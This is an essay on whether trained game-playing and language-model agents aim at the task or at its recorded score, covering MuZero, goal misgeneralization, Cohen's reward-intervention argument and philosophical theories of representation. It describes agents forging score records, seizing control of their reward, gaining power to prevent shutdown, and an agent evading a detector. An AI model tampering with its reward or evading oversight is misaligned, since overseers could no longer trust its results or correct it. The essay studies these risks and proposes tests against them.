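Results like AlphaZero's depended on having the rules. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described a "huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned estimate, especially when the environment is complex. MuZero, which DeepMind published the following year, replaced the rules engine inside the search with three learned functions:

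s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go boards or 32 frames of a video game, into an internal state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action a, and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. The prediction function f returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. To look three moves ahead, the search applies h once and g three times, without accessing the real game.

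In training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the situation at the start and applies g to the next five actions that actually happened. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce this loss:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

For each k from 0 to 5, the sum includes three terms. They compare the predicted reward with the observed reward u, the predicted value with a target z based on later results, and the predicted move probabilities with those from the search. In board games, the program omits the reward term, and z is the final result.

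None of these terms compares an internal state with a board. Two boards could share an internal state if they called for the same predictions, and an internal state needn't contain enough information to reconstruct the position. (Later studies, such as *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), try to interpret what the internal states contain.)

The rules also constrain the search less. MuZero checks moves against the real game's rules only at the root, the current position. Further down the tree, the search can try a cross on an occupied square, and g will return some internal state for it. In practice the network soon learns to give such moves a low probability, because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

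In Go, the learned model was at least as good as a perfect one. MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, and its search still matched AlphaZero's at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in these games, which fits Bengio's point about complexity.

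### What the training data would have to contain

MuZero's search can represent more than AlphaZero's because its internal states don't have to correspond to legal positions. But its actions are still moves in the game, and its model can predict only what it has learned from recorded play.

Suppose a random fault turns one in a thousand lost games into recorded wins. The training loss for value is lowest when the prediction equals the average result, so the predicted value of a lost position rises from −1 to −0.998. The fault affects the prediction in the same way as a small amount of luck in the game. If one particular sequence of legal moves always caused the fault, every game containing that sequence would be recorded as a win. The model could then learn to value the sequence highly by associating those moves with winning, without representing a memory cell.

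A crash might leave no trace in the training data. MuZero sends a board game to the training process as soon as the game finishes, and a game that crashes the program never finishes. The model would learn about crashes only if a programmer saved those games and gave them a result, such as a loss. In Atari, the program sends its latest moves every 200 moves, so training would probably include most of a crashed game but perhaps not the crash.

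The learned model leaves out resets for a different reason. Training treats the end of a game as permanent, so the model predicts that nothing more will happen, although the machine actually clears the board and starts again. To represent a reset, the model would need recorded sequences that continue from one game into the next, and some reward or result that depended on the reset. The same is true of overwriting a finished game's score before the training update reads it.

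MuZero scored 0 in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, while human testers scored about 4,750. Points in that game are hard to reach by chance, so MuZero's training data probably contained very few. A model can't learn the value of an outcome that its data never includes, unless it generalizes from something similar.

### Models of screens and models built from text

Other learned models predict the screen itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in large problems. Models that compress the image and can still reconstruct it need less computation, but the researchers think these models use most of their capacity on detail that may not matter.

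If recordings included glitches, frozen screens and restarts, a model trained to predict the screen would have to represent them, whether or not they affected the score. It might represent a crash as a picture that stops changing. MuZero's model would need to represent the crash only if it affected rewards, results or the choice of moves. A screen is also a record, so a planner that used the screen-predicting model to look for images of won boards would have a record-directed objective, even if the model was accurate.

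Language-model agents that use computers have much broader models because they learn from text on many subjects, including memory, file formats and software bugs. Masterjun's explanation is on a public web page, so a language model may well have trained on it. Such an agent could predict that editing a score file would raise the score, even if this never happened in its training tasks. It may also be able to type commands, so it can consider actions that affect any part of the machine. In ImpossibleBench, a coding agent could find the conflict between the specification and the tests just by reading them.

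Hobson had this kind of planner in mind. The agent won't necessarily choose to tamper, but with a model this broad, we can no longer rely on the search being unable to represent tampering.

### What the learned value function can still bring in

Searching with the intended rules can guarantee that the player never chooses a move because it foresaw a change to memory outside the game. But the network's estimate v may still not be about who wins under those rules, because the network learned v from the results recorded during training.

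How much this matters depends on how often the search reaches the end of the game. With five free squares left in tic-tac-toe, there are only 325 possible sequences of moves, so in a search of 800 simulations most of the values in the tree can come from the rules engine. Chess searches usually stop long before checkmate. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional program it faced. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero compensated for the smaller number by using its network to focus on the most promising variations.

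Suppose a storage fault during training recorded a win for White in every game that reached a certain unusual arrangement of pawns. The network would learn to give positions with that arrangement a value close to 1, on a scale from 0 (a loss for White) to 1 (a win), however bad they were. Suppose 100 simulations later pass through a move that leads to this arrangement. Ninety stop at a network estimate of about 1, and ten reach the end of the game and end in a loss. The average is about 0.9, so the search ranks this move above a sound one worth 0.6. When playing White, the program would therefore aim for positions that had false records in training, even though its rules engine is perfect and every position in its search tree is legal. It would continue to do so after someone repaired the storage, until further training corrected the estimates.

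AlphaZero's network receives recent boards and a few facts about the game, such as the number of moves played and the right to castle. From these, it can learn that certain positions tend to end in recorded wins. It doesn't receive the contents of the score register or any sign that a fault is about to occur, so it can't respond to a chance to change the record unless that chance shows up in the game.

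## Training in which the game and its record never disagree

Storage faults like the one that credited White with false wins are unusual, and in most training games the record is correct. If the score register contains a 1 after every game that X wins and a 0 after every other game, a player that aims to win and one that aims for a 1 in the register earn the same reward. The training data then give no reason to expect one objective over the other. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the evidence fits two or more hypotheses equally well.

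### What one disagreement is worth

Suppose an ideal reasoner wants to know what training rewards. One hypothesis is that reward follows the game, and the other is that it follows the record. The reasoner begins with a probability of 0.1 for the record, which makes the odds 1 to 9. Bayes's rule gives the odds after each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | reward follows the record) / P(evidence | reward follows the game)

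In an ordinary game, X wins and the reward is 1. This is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. After a million ordinary games, the probability that reward follows the record is still 0.1.

Suppose the trainers replay the moves behind the false win that one flipped bit produced, see that X hasn't won, and give a reward of 0. To allow for mistakes, let the probability of this reward be 0.99 if reward follows the game and 0.01 if it follows the record. The odds that reward follows the record fall from 1/9 to 1/9 × 1/99 = 1/891, and the probability drops from 0.1 to about 0.001.

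If nobody notices the fault, the training update uses the register's 1 as the reward. The same calculation then multiplies the odds by 99 instead of dividing them, and the probability rises to about 0.92. A single separating case therefore shifts the odds more than any number of ordinary games, but it favours the task-scoped objective only if someone corrects the reward.

### Why a network is not an ideal reasoner

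Training a neural network starts from one set of parameters and changes them a little at a time in directions that would have improved the results. The network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. After training, it may behave as if it had either objective, a mixture of the two, or none.

If two sets of parameters produce the same outputs in every training game, the rewards can't favour either of them. The only term in AlphaZero's loss that could still favour one is the penalty on large parameters, and there is no obvious reason why smaller parameters would make an objective about the game more likely.

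*Inductive bias* takes the place of the prior probability. It is the tendency of a network design and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. It depends on the network's structure, its starting parameters and anything it learned earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect networks to pick up a substitute goal, or proxy, when the proxy uses simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Nobody knows how to turn such tendencies into a figure like 0.1, so the calculation above is only a rough guide to what a real network will do.

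One separating case also has much less effect on a learner that changes gradually. In the tic-tac-toe program, a single game with a corrected reward of 0 lowers a table entry from 1 to 0.9, and ten ordinary wins with the same final board then raise it to about 0.97. Developers who want separating cases to have a lasting effect need to include them regularly.

### The coin at the end of the level

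Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

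In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report success rates from repeating the experiment. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple script that chose at random between running right and jumping right. The script succeeded that often because the coin was frequently in its path. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

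The problem seems easy to remedy in this game. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in a level, so the training levels didn't have to cover every position used in the test.

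A maze experiment was less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

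In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. The estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible, and highest just before the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The same training seems to have taught the first part to favour moving right and the second to favour the wall, so such an agent may have no single learned objective.

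Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their algorithm used 50 levels with the coin in new places, and no rewards, to construct two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person could then choose the correct one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, which makes the result harder to check. The comparison also leaves out an agent trained with randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from the wrong goal and how many from the difficulty of the levels.

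These experiments are a few years old and used networks trained on one simple game at a time. Agents that start from a language model have very different inductive biases, so the 2% figure may not carry over to them. More importantly here, moving the coin separated it from the wall, but the program still recorded 10 points whenever the agent reached the coin. An agent trained on randomly placed coins could be aiming for the coin or for the recorded points, and none of these tests would show which.

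### A number on a box

In the test levels, the CoinRun agent received no feedback that could have corrected it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider a more capable agent that keeps receiving feedback and can run experiments to find out what the feedback depends on. They conclude that this agent would come to favour the record.

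Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He describes a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box removes the need to describe what people want, so if something still goes wrong, a badly written goal isn't the cause.

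The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In the *distal model*, reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal model*, reward equals the number that the camera sees. Nothing has come between the box and the camera, so both models fit the past perfectly. For tic-tac-toe, the distal model is that reward comes from winning, and the proximal model is that it comes from the number in the register.

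The ideal reasoner has to wait for a fault, but the agent can make the two models' predictions differ by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No similar test could refute the proximal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

The argument has six assumptions, each about a sufficiently advanced agent:

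1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would probably give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, at any contest it is possible to win.

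If all six hold, the agent runs the test, adopts the proximal model and takes control of whatever determines the number the camera sees. People might turn it off, so it also has reason to gain enough power to stop them. Cohen expects it to keep using resources to make its reward slightly more secure, which would leave people without energy they need for things like growing food.

### Does a trained agent try to get reward?

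In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the first assumption. An agent might not be trying to get reward, and so might never form hypotheses about the source of its reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. That choice is a separating case, and he expects most trained agents to choose the task.

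His reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing trash, picking it up and dropping it in. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but that gives it no reason to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less trash would end up in the can.

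Turner argues that when training selects for reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, as redness accompanied the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. Turner is responding to the claim that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it.

This answer repeats the underdetermination argument, which shows that a player trained on recorded wins need not aim for either the record or real wins. Turner relies on the order of learning to predict which objective will form. He tentatively thinks an agent will acquire goals related to its task before it has any thoughts about reward, and will then avoid changes that would replace those goals. He also expects capable agents to place some weaker value on reward.

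A language model could learn in a different order, because it may have read a great deal about reward and training before its own reinforcement learning begins. Training could then strengthen reasoning about reward that the model can already do. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed pretrained language models, and a later note in his essay limits its argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. According to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A planner such as MuZero, which searches for actions with high predicted reward in Atari games, seems a plausible example of one.

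Cohen's own reply is to imagine an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts to work out from the score what counts as success. However its goal is described, the agent treats some observation as information about that goal, and the observation has a physical source that the agent might be able to control.

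This is a good argument about agents that have to learn their goals as they act, but it applies less well to the tic-tac-toe player, whose task never changes and which doesn't receive the score as an input. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, adds that people, unlike agents whose training has ended, keep learning from feedback while they act.

Turner and Cohen also disagree about evolution. Turner points out that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but didn't produce people whose main aim is to do so. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only through lives people have lived, so it hasn't yet adapted human motives to the existence of sperm banks. A reinforcement learning system, by contrast, can train on situations simulated by a learned model of the world.

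Imagined situations can't remove the ambiguity by themselves, though. They also need rewards, and a model that learned to predict reward only from games with correct records has no data on what a forged win earns. Training on its guesses would strengthen whichever objective those guesses happened to match.

### When would an agent run the test?

Assumptions 2 to 4 are about whether testing is worthwhile, which depends on the size of p, the agent's probability for the proximal model. Suppose a player wins 80% of its games, and it has to give up one game, worth 0.8 on average, to find out whether a forged score counts. If it does, the player can earn 1 in every later game instead of 0.8. With N games remaining, the test pays if

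p × 0.2 × N > 0.8, or N > 4/p

If p = 0.1, the test is worthwhile for a player with more than 40 games left. If p is one in a billion, the player would need more than four billion games left. A player that cares only about its next five rewards has no reason to run the test, even at p = 0.1.

A player might also avoid the test because it doesn't plan in this way. Cohen has designed an idealized agent that violates assumption 2 by being pessimistic. It considers many plausible models and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. For any very unusual plan, including an experiment on its reward, some model will predict a bad result. He doesn't expect ordinary progress in the field to produce such an agent by accident.

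Cohen accepts that assumption 3 fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a very short description of the program's world, while the alternative hypothesis has to describe a planet with a computer that simulates chess and sends a reward. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, as it does for AIXI, thirty extra bits would make it about a billion times less likely, and describing a planet presumably takes many more. He also finds it hard to see how a chess program could test the second hypothesis, short of using its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching, so assumption 4 looks doubtful as well.

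The exception covers AlphaZero and the simple tic-tac-toe learner. It probably doesn't cover a player with a broad model of computers. Such a player already has most of what it needs to describe the register, so the proximal model adds very little complexity.

One of the podcast's hosts suggests blocking the camera a few times during training and marking the resulting rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that if the trainers do this by pressing a button, a slightly longer proximal model still fits, in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He adds that repeated moves like this might make the proximal model so complicated that an agent would never consider it, and he would like people to investigate this.

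He thinks a capable agent would handle the CoinRun problem well by testing whether the end of the level or the coin earned points, then changing its behaviour. But the same willingness to consider alternatives leads the agent in the box example to the camera. On this view, better reasoning corrects mistakes about which part of the task earns reward, but also makes the agent more likely to discover that the record alone is enough to earn it.

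The last two assumptions concern power, and an agent could have an objective directed at the record even if neither holds. Cohen proposes making assumption 5 fail by sealing the agent and its human operator in an enclosure and having the agent care only about rewards it receives before the enclosure opens.

### Which faults could trainers simulate?

Trainers could create every possible single-bit fault in the tic-tac-toe board, which has 5,478 reachable states of 18 bits each, for a total of 98,604 cases. They could also change the score register or make the referee read an old board. They can do all of this in a simulated copy of the program, while a separate log records the moves the players actually made.

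The reward should then be the result of applying the rules to the log, whatever the register contains, so a false win receives no reward. If play can continue, a player that restores the changed cell and goes on to win receives the usual 1. The repair itself should not receive extra reward, because a player that could cause faults would then have a reason to cause them and repair them.

The player must also be able to notice the fault. If it sees only the nine cells, a false win can look exactly like a real one, and the corrected rewards would only lower its estimate for that board. A player that also sees the last few boards can tell that a cross appeared when nobody had moved.

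Accidental faults may not teach a player what to do when it could forge a record itself. Trainers would have to teach that by offering forgery as a possible action and giving it no reward. This is risky if their check is imperfect, since any forgery they miss gets rewarded. For example, the REALab agent escaped its detector by learning to move its blocks a little at a time.

A larger system has far more possible faults than anyone could list. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 100 billion bits. The circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers also used an effect that its designers hadn't thought to include. Trainers would have to hope that a varied sample of faults is enough. The CoinRun replication offers some support for this, but the maze suggests that cases close to ordinary play may not be varied enough.

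### The record that training cannot test

Even a perfect sample would leave one record untested. The trainers' corrected result must be stored in a second record, r′, before the training update can use it. The reward equals the number in r′ in every training game, including every simulated fault, so an objective about r′ earns full reward throughout training, just as an objective about the register did before.

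The trainers could corrupt r′ as well and take the reward from a third store, but then an objective about the third store would fit every case. The update always uses whatever reward it reads from some store, so no training episode can reward a player for a result that differs from that number. Cohen and colleagues find the same limit from the agent's side, concluding that the agent can never fully distinguish the message from what the message is about.

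How much this matters depends on inductive bias. The tic-tac-toe player receives no information about r′ and can't change it, so it would be surprising if training gave the player an objective about r′. A player that knows how its training works could easily represent r′. Experience with many other faults might still lead it to disregard r′, as the CoinRun agent went for coins in places where it had never seen one. But moving the coin changed something the agent could see, and none of the experiments tested anything like r′.

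The limit applies only to what a player can learn from rewards. After training, an inspector can let a player choose between a real win and a false number in r′ without giving any reward. With the same likelihoods as before, choosing the real win would be as strong evidence against a record-directed objective as the corrected false win was. If the player recognized the test, it might choose the real win for other reasons, and the evidence would be much weaker.

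## What makes a learned objective about the game rather than its record

Letting a trained player choose between a real win and a false number can reveal its objective only if there is a fact about what that objective is. The realization map doesn't supply that fact, because it determines which board the cells store but not what the player's internal states represent. Suppose the capable tic-tac-toe player has an internal state, W, that becomes active whenever the player considers a won position, real or imagined, and suppose the player chooses moves that it expects to lead to such positions. The objective is task-scoped if W represents three crosses placed by legal moves, and record-directed if W represents the contents of the cells or the register. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, often using a frog as their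 example.

### The frog's detector

A frog catches flies by darting out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. Each time, a detector in its brain becomes active. This activity might represent a fly, or food, or a small, dark, moving thing, or a pattern on the retina.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* uses a toad and a worm to separate two disputes. In the first, people who argue over "fly", "food" and "moving thing" agree that the state is about an object in front of the animal, and differ only over which property of the object it represents. The second, the *distality problem*, is over which link in a causal chain a state represents. The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and signals from the retina activate the detector. All of these cause the detector's activity, so it isn't obvious why the state should represent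 the fly rather than the light or the retinal pattern.

The distality problem is separate from the problem of explaining error. An error occurs if the frog snaps at a pellet, because a state that represents flies has occurred without a fly. The distality problem arises even when a real fly is present and everything works. We need to solve it before we can count errors, because if the state represents a retinal pattern, a pellet that produces the same pattern causes no error.

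The flipped bit raises the same difficulty, because the false win it produces also activates W. This activation is an error if W represents a legal win, but correct if W represents the cells or the register.

### What the state carries information about

Fred Dretske's answer begins with an account of information in which a state *indicates* a condition if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of the condition given the state is 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them.

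In training without faults, W indicates a legal win, three crosses in the cells and a 1 in the register, so we can't tell from indication alone which of them W is about. Now suppose that a fault in the cells causes one in a thousand apparent wins. Given W, the probability of three crosses in the cells is still 1, but the probability of a legal win is 0.999, so strictly W no longer indicates a legal win. Judged by information alone, W is therefore better understood as being about the record than about the game as soon as the two can differ.

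Dretske saw a similar problem in ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down into oxygen-free sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upward to their death. The magnets may then be wrongly indicating where the sediment is or correctly indicating local magnetic north, and nothing about the bacteria seems to determine which.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's state represents the distant condition if the creature has several ways of detecting that condition and can learn new ones. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and later learns their smell. No fixed list covers all the sights, sounds and smells that could come to activate the rat's state, but they are all signs of the snake.

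Even if the player has several sources, such as the cells, an image of the display and the referee's announcement, all three could be signs of the cells, because the display and the referee both get the board from the cells. To track the game, the player needs a source that doesn't depend on the cells, such as a separate log of moves. The log and the cells have only the moves in common, so if the player has both, Dretske's answer implies that its objective is about the game.

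Barry Loewer raised the most serious objection for a trained network when he pointed out that a creature's learning ends at death, so its list of signs is then complete. A network's list may be complete before it is even deployed, because developers often stop training by then, and W might represent only "a line in the cells or in the log". Garson replies that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits, so its content is never a finite list. This reply helps only if training gave the player a general ability to recruit new signs. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer informational theories still pick out the wrong link in the chain and don't fully explain error.

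### What training kept the state for

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead hold that what a state represents depends on why evolution or learning preserved the systems that produce or use it. Millikan concentrates on the systems that use it. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau gives the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response would help the monkey survive. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents food, because snapping fed frogs only when food was there.

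Neander focuses on how the state is produced. A frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. On her theory, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving.

A story by Paul Pietroski shows how much these theories differ. The kimu are imaginary creatures who are all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory the brain state represents an absence of snorf, and on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski thought behaviour could support his own view that it represents red, because these kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted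 a red flag among them.

For the tic-tac-toe player, training takes the place of evolution. Millikan's question becomes what condition explains why acting on W led to reward. A legal win and a line in the cells explain it equally well unless training included faults. Uncorrected faults then favour the line, and corrected ones favour the legal win, just as they did for the ideal reasoner. (The 1 in the register corresponds more closely to the frog's nourishment, which is the benefit and not what the state represents.)

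Papineau's own theory starts with desires and gives a different result. On his view, a desire is for the effect that explains why selection favoured it. Training favoured the player's objective because it led to 1s in the register, so the objective would be about the reward signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone may want sex but not babies, even if selection favoured that desire because it led to babies. Turner made a similar point about reward.

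Neander also has a rule for the distality problem. The frog's visual system responds to light from the fly as a means of responding to the fly, and not the other way round, so the state represents the fly. Likewise, W responds to the cells as a means of responding to the moves, so by this rule W represents the game. But the same rule might imply that W represents a mistake by O, because perfect play in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so every win for X follows such a mistake.

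I think the best objection to all these theories is that they seem wrong to rely on history. Suppose a programmer types in, by hand, the parameters that training produced. The copy makes the same choices as the original in every situation, so it poses the same risk of forging its score. But nothing selected the copy's states, so on these theories they represent nothing. Philosophers discuss this problem through Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats the case as a challenge to evolutionary theories.

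An alternative account of function leaves out training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, bases a system's function on what people design, deploy or use it for. A component's function is whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows about it. For example, certain minerals made Roman concrete durable in seawater, although the Romans couldn't have known about their structure. Developers deploy the player to win by the rules, so on this account W would presumably represent a legal win. But the account describes what the player is supposed to do, which may be a poor guide to what it will do. If the player forged its score, the account would only classify this as a malfunction.

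Philosophers have also applied selection theories to language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that further training for factual accuracy can give a model's internal states content about the world, because states survive this training by helping the model produce true answers. Mallory examines an algorithm that represents words as lists of numbers in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, and concludes that the lists describe the contexts in which words appear. Both can be right, since the two kinds of system are trained differently. But training for accuracy also depends on a record, such as a rater's verdict. If raters sometimes mistake falsehoods for truths, the surviving states may be those that help the model satisfy raters.

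### What best explains the play

On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has whatever goals best explain and predict its behaviour, so his approach doesn't need a state like W. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes for that goal.

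On Dennett's approach, we can tell whether a player's objective concerns the game, the cells or the register only from cases where the three differ. A player that clears a false cross and plays on is best explained as aiming for a legal win, while one that forges its score after a loss is best explained as aiming for the register. We could therefore attribute any of the three objectives to a player, depending on what it does.

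The main objection is that several explanations may fit a system's behavior equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering fits the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behavior. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property, and that measuring it shows only how well a model fits a system. Chalmers makes a milder point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that theories based on use work better for abstract concepts but often leave many indeterminacies.

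Some of this indeterminacy is harmless, because developers don't need to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation the player could meet. If the predictions differ somewhere, a further test could in principle separate the explanations. False beliefs cause more trouble, because a player that accepts a false win may not care whether the win was legal, or may not know about the fault.

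### Which part of its own model the player uses

A capable player may represent the moves, the cells and the register separately. It might predict, for example, that a memory fault would change the cells but not which moves the players made. Its objective is about whichever part of its model it uses to score plans. If it scores a plan to overwrite the cells as a loss, its objective concerns the moves.

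This answer can also fail to settle whether an objective is about the game or its record. The simple learner doesn't distinguish a board from the memory cells that store it, so its objective, if it has one, isn't about one more than the other.

But someone has to know which part of the model represents the moves, and the distality problem applies to that part just as it did to W. Relations within the model help identify it. For example, a part that the model predicts will survive a memory fault unchanged is unlikely to represent the cells. It might still represent a log that never fails, though, because the player would predict the same behavior for such a log as for the moves.

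The parts of a network that encode its goal may also be hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw parameters. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can implement the same goal in many ways. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from simple networks and artificial data, especially since other researchers have decoded board positions from the internal activity of game-playing networks.

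In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out the fine-grained content people assume mental representations have. But the question about the player requires only fairly coarse distinctions. We need to separate moves, cells and a register, which can differ physically, but we don't need to distinguish "three crosses in a line" from "a win for X".

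### A robot with no goal

Perhaps some systems have no objective for these theories to interpret. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the writer Scott Alexander describes a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the camera image is blue enough. An observer would say it exists to destroy blue things.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot keeps shooting the hologram and ignores the projector. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaching it about holograms makes no difference, because the code that fires the laser doesn't use that knowledge. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens to the camera, the robot shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens.

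He concludes that the robot only executes its program and isn't minimizing anything, and that any goal belonged to the people who built it. By this reasoning, it is a mistake to ask whether the simple tic-tac-toe learner wants wins or 1s, because it only outputs the square with the highest table entry.

This seems right about the robot and nearly right about the learner, but it doesn't extend to a player that plans. In the comments, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a grid of coloured cells, gives negative value to blue ones, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. This robot also shoots the hologram, but because of a false prediction. If its model covered projectors, it would shoot the projector, while Alexander's robot would keep shooting the hologram. Whether a system's acts depend on predicted results is a fact about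 how it works, so a claim about its goal can be right or wrong.

The second robot's goal is still unclear, though. Another commenter pointed out that it could reduce the blue in its grid by changing its camera. Unless its utility function also requires the grid to match the world, this is as good as reducing the blue in the world itself. The distality problem therefore also arises in a system that plans toward a goal.

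### Telling the player about the fault

The hologram room suggests a test for the tic-tac-toe player. The cells show three crosses in a line and the register contains 1. A tester tells the player that a fault produced the last cross, and lets it either end the game or clear that square and play on. Only a player that aims for a legal win has a reason to play on.

This case isn't enough by itself, because a player might have learned to reject any win whenever it hears about a fault. The table adds three cases in which X really won. It shows whether each kind of player would treat the game as won, meaning it would stop trying to change the result.

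| What the tester truthfully reports | Aims for a legal win | Aims for a line in the cells | Aims for a 1 in the register | Rejects any win after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault added the winning cross, and the register contains 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| X won, but a fault then erased a winning cross; the register still contains 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| X won, but a fault then changed the register to 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
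| X won, and a fault changed only the colours on the display | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

To take the test, the player must understand the report, believe it, and know that the cells can change without a move. It must also be able to work out the position that legal play had reached, for instance from earlier boards. The simple learner can't read the report and would treat any line of 1s as a win. This would show a lack of understanding, not a preference for the cells.

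Testers can check for understanding by first asking the player, with nothing at stake, what a log of the moves would show. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates a model's abilities from its willingness to use them. It measures that willingness and finds that most of the models it tested are not fully goal-directed.

Even a player that gives the right answer in every row may have learned only how to respond to such reports. A language model's training data probably includes many texts in which people say that a forged result doesn't count. The model could classify the four cases correctly while something else determined its moves in ordinary play, just as the robot's extra module could understand holograms while the laser kept firing.

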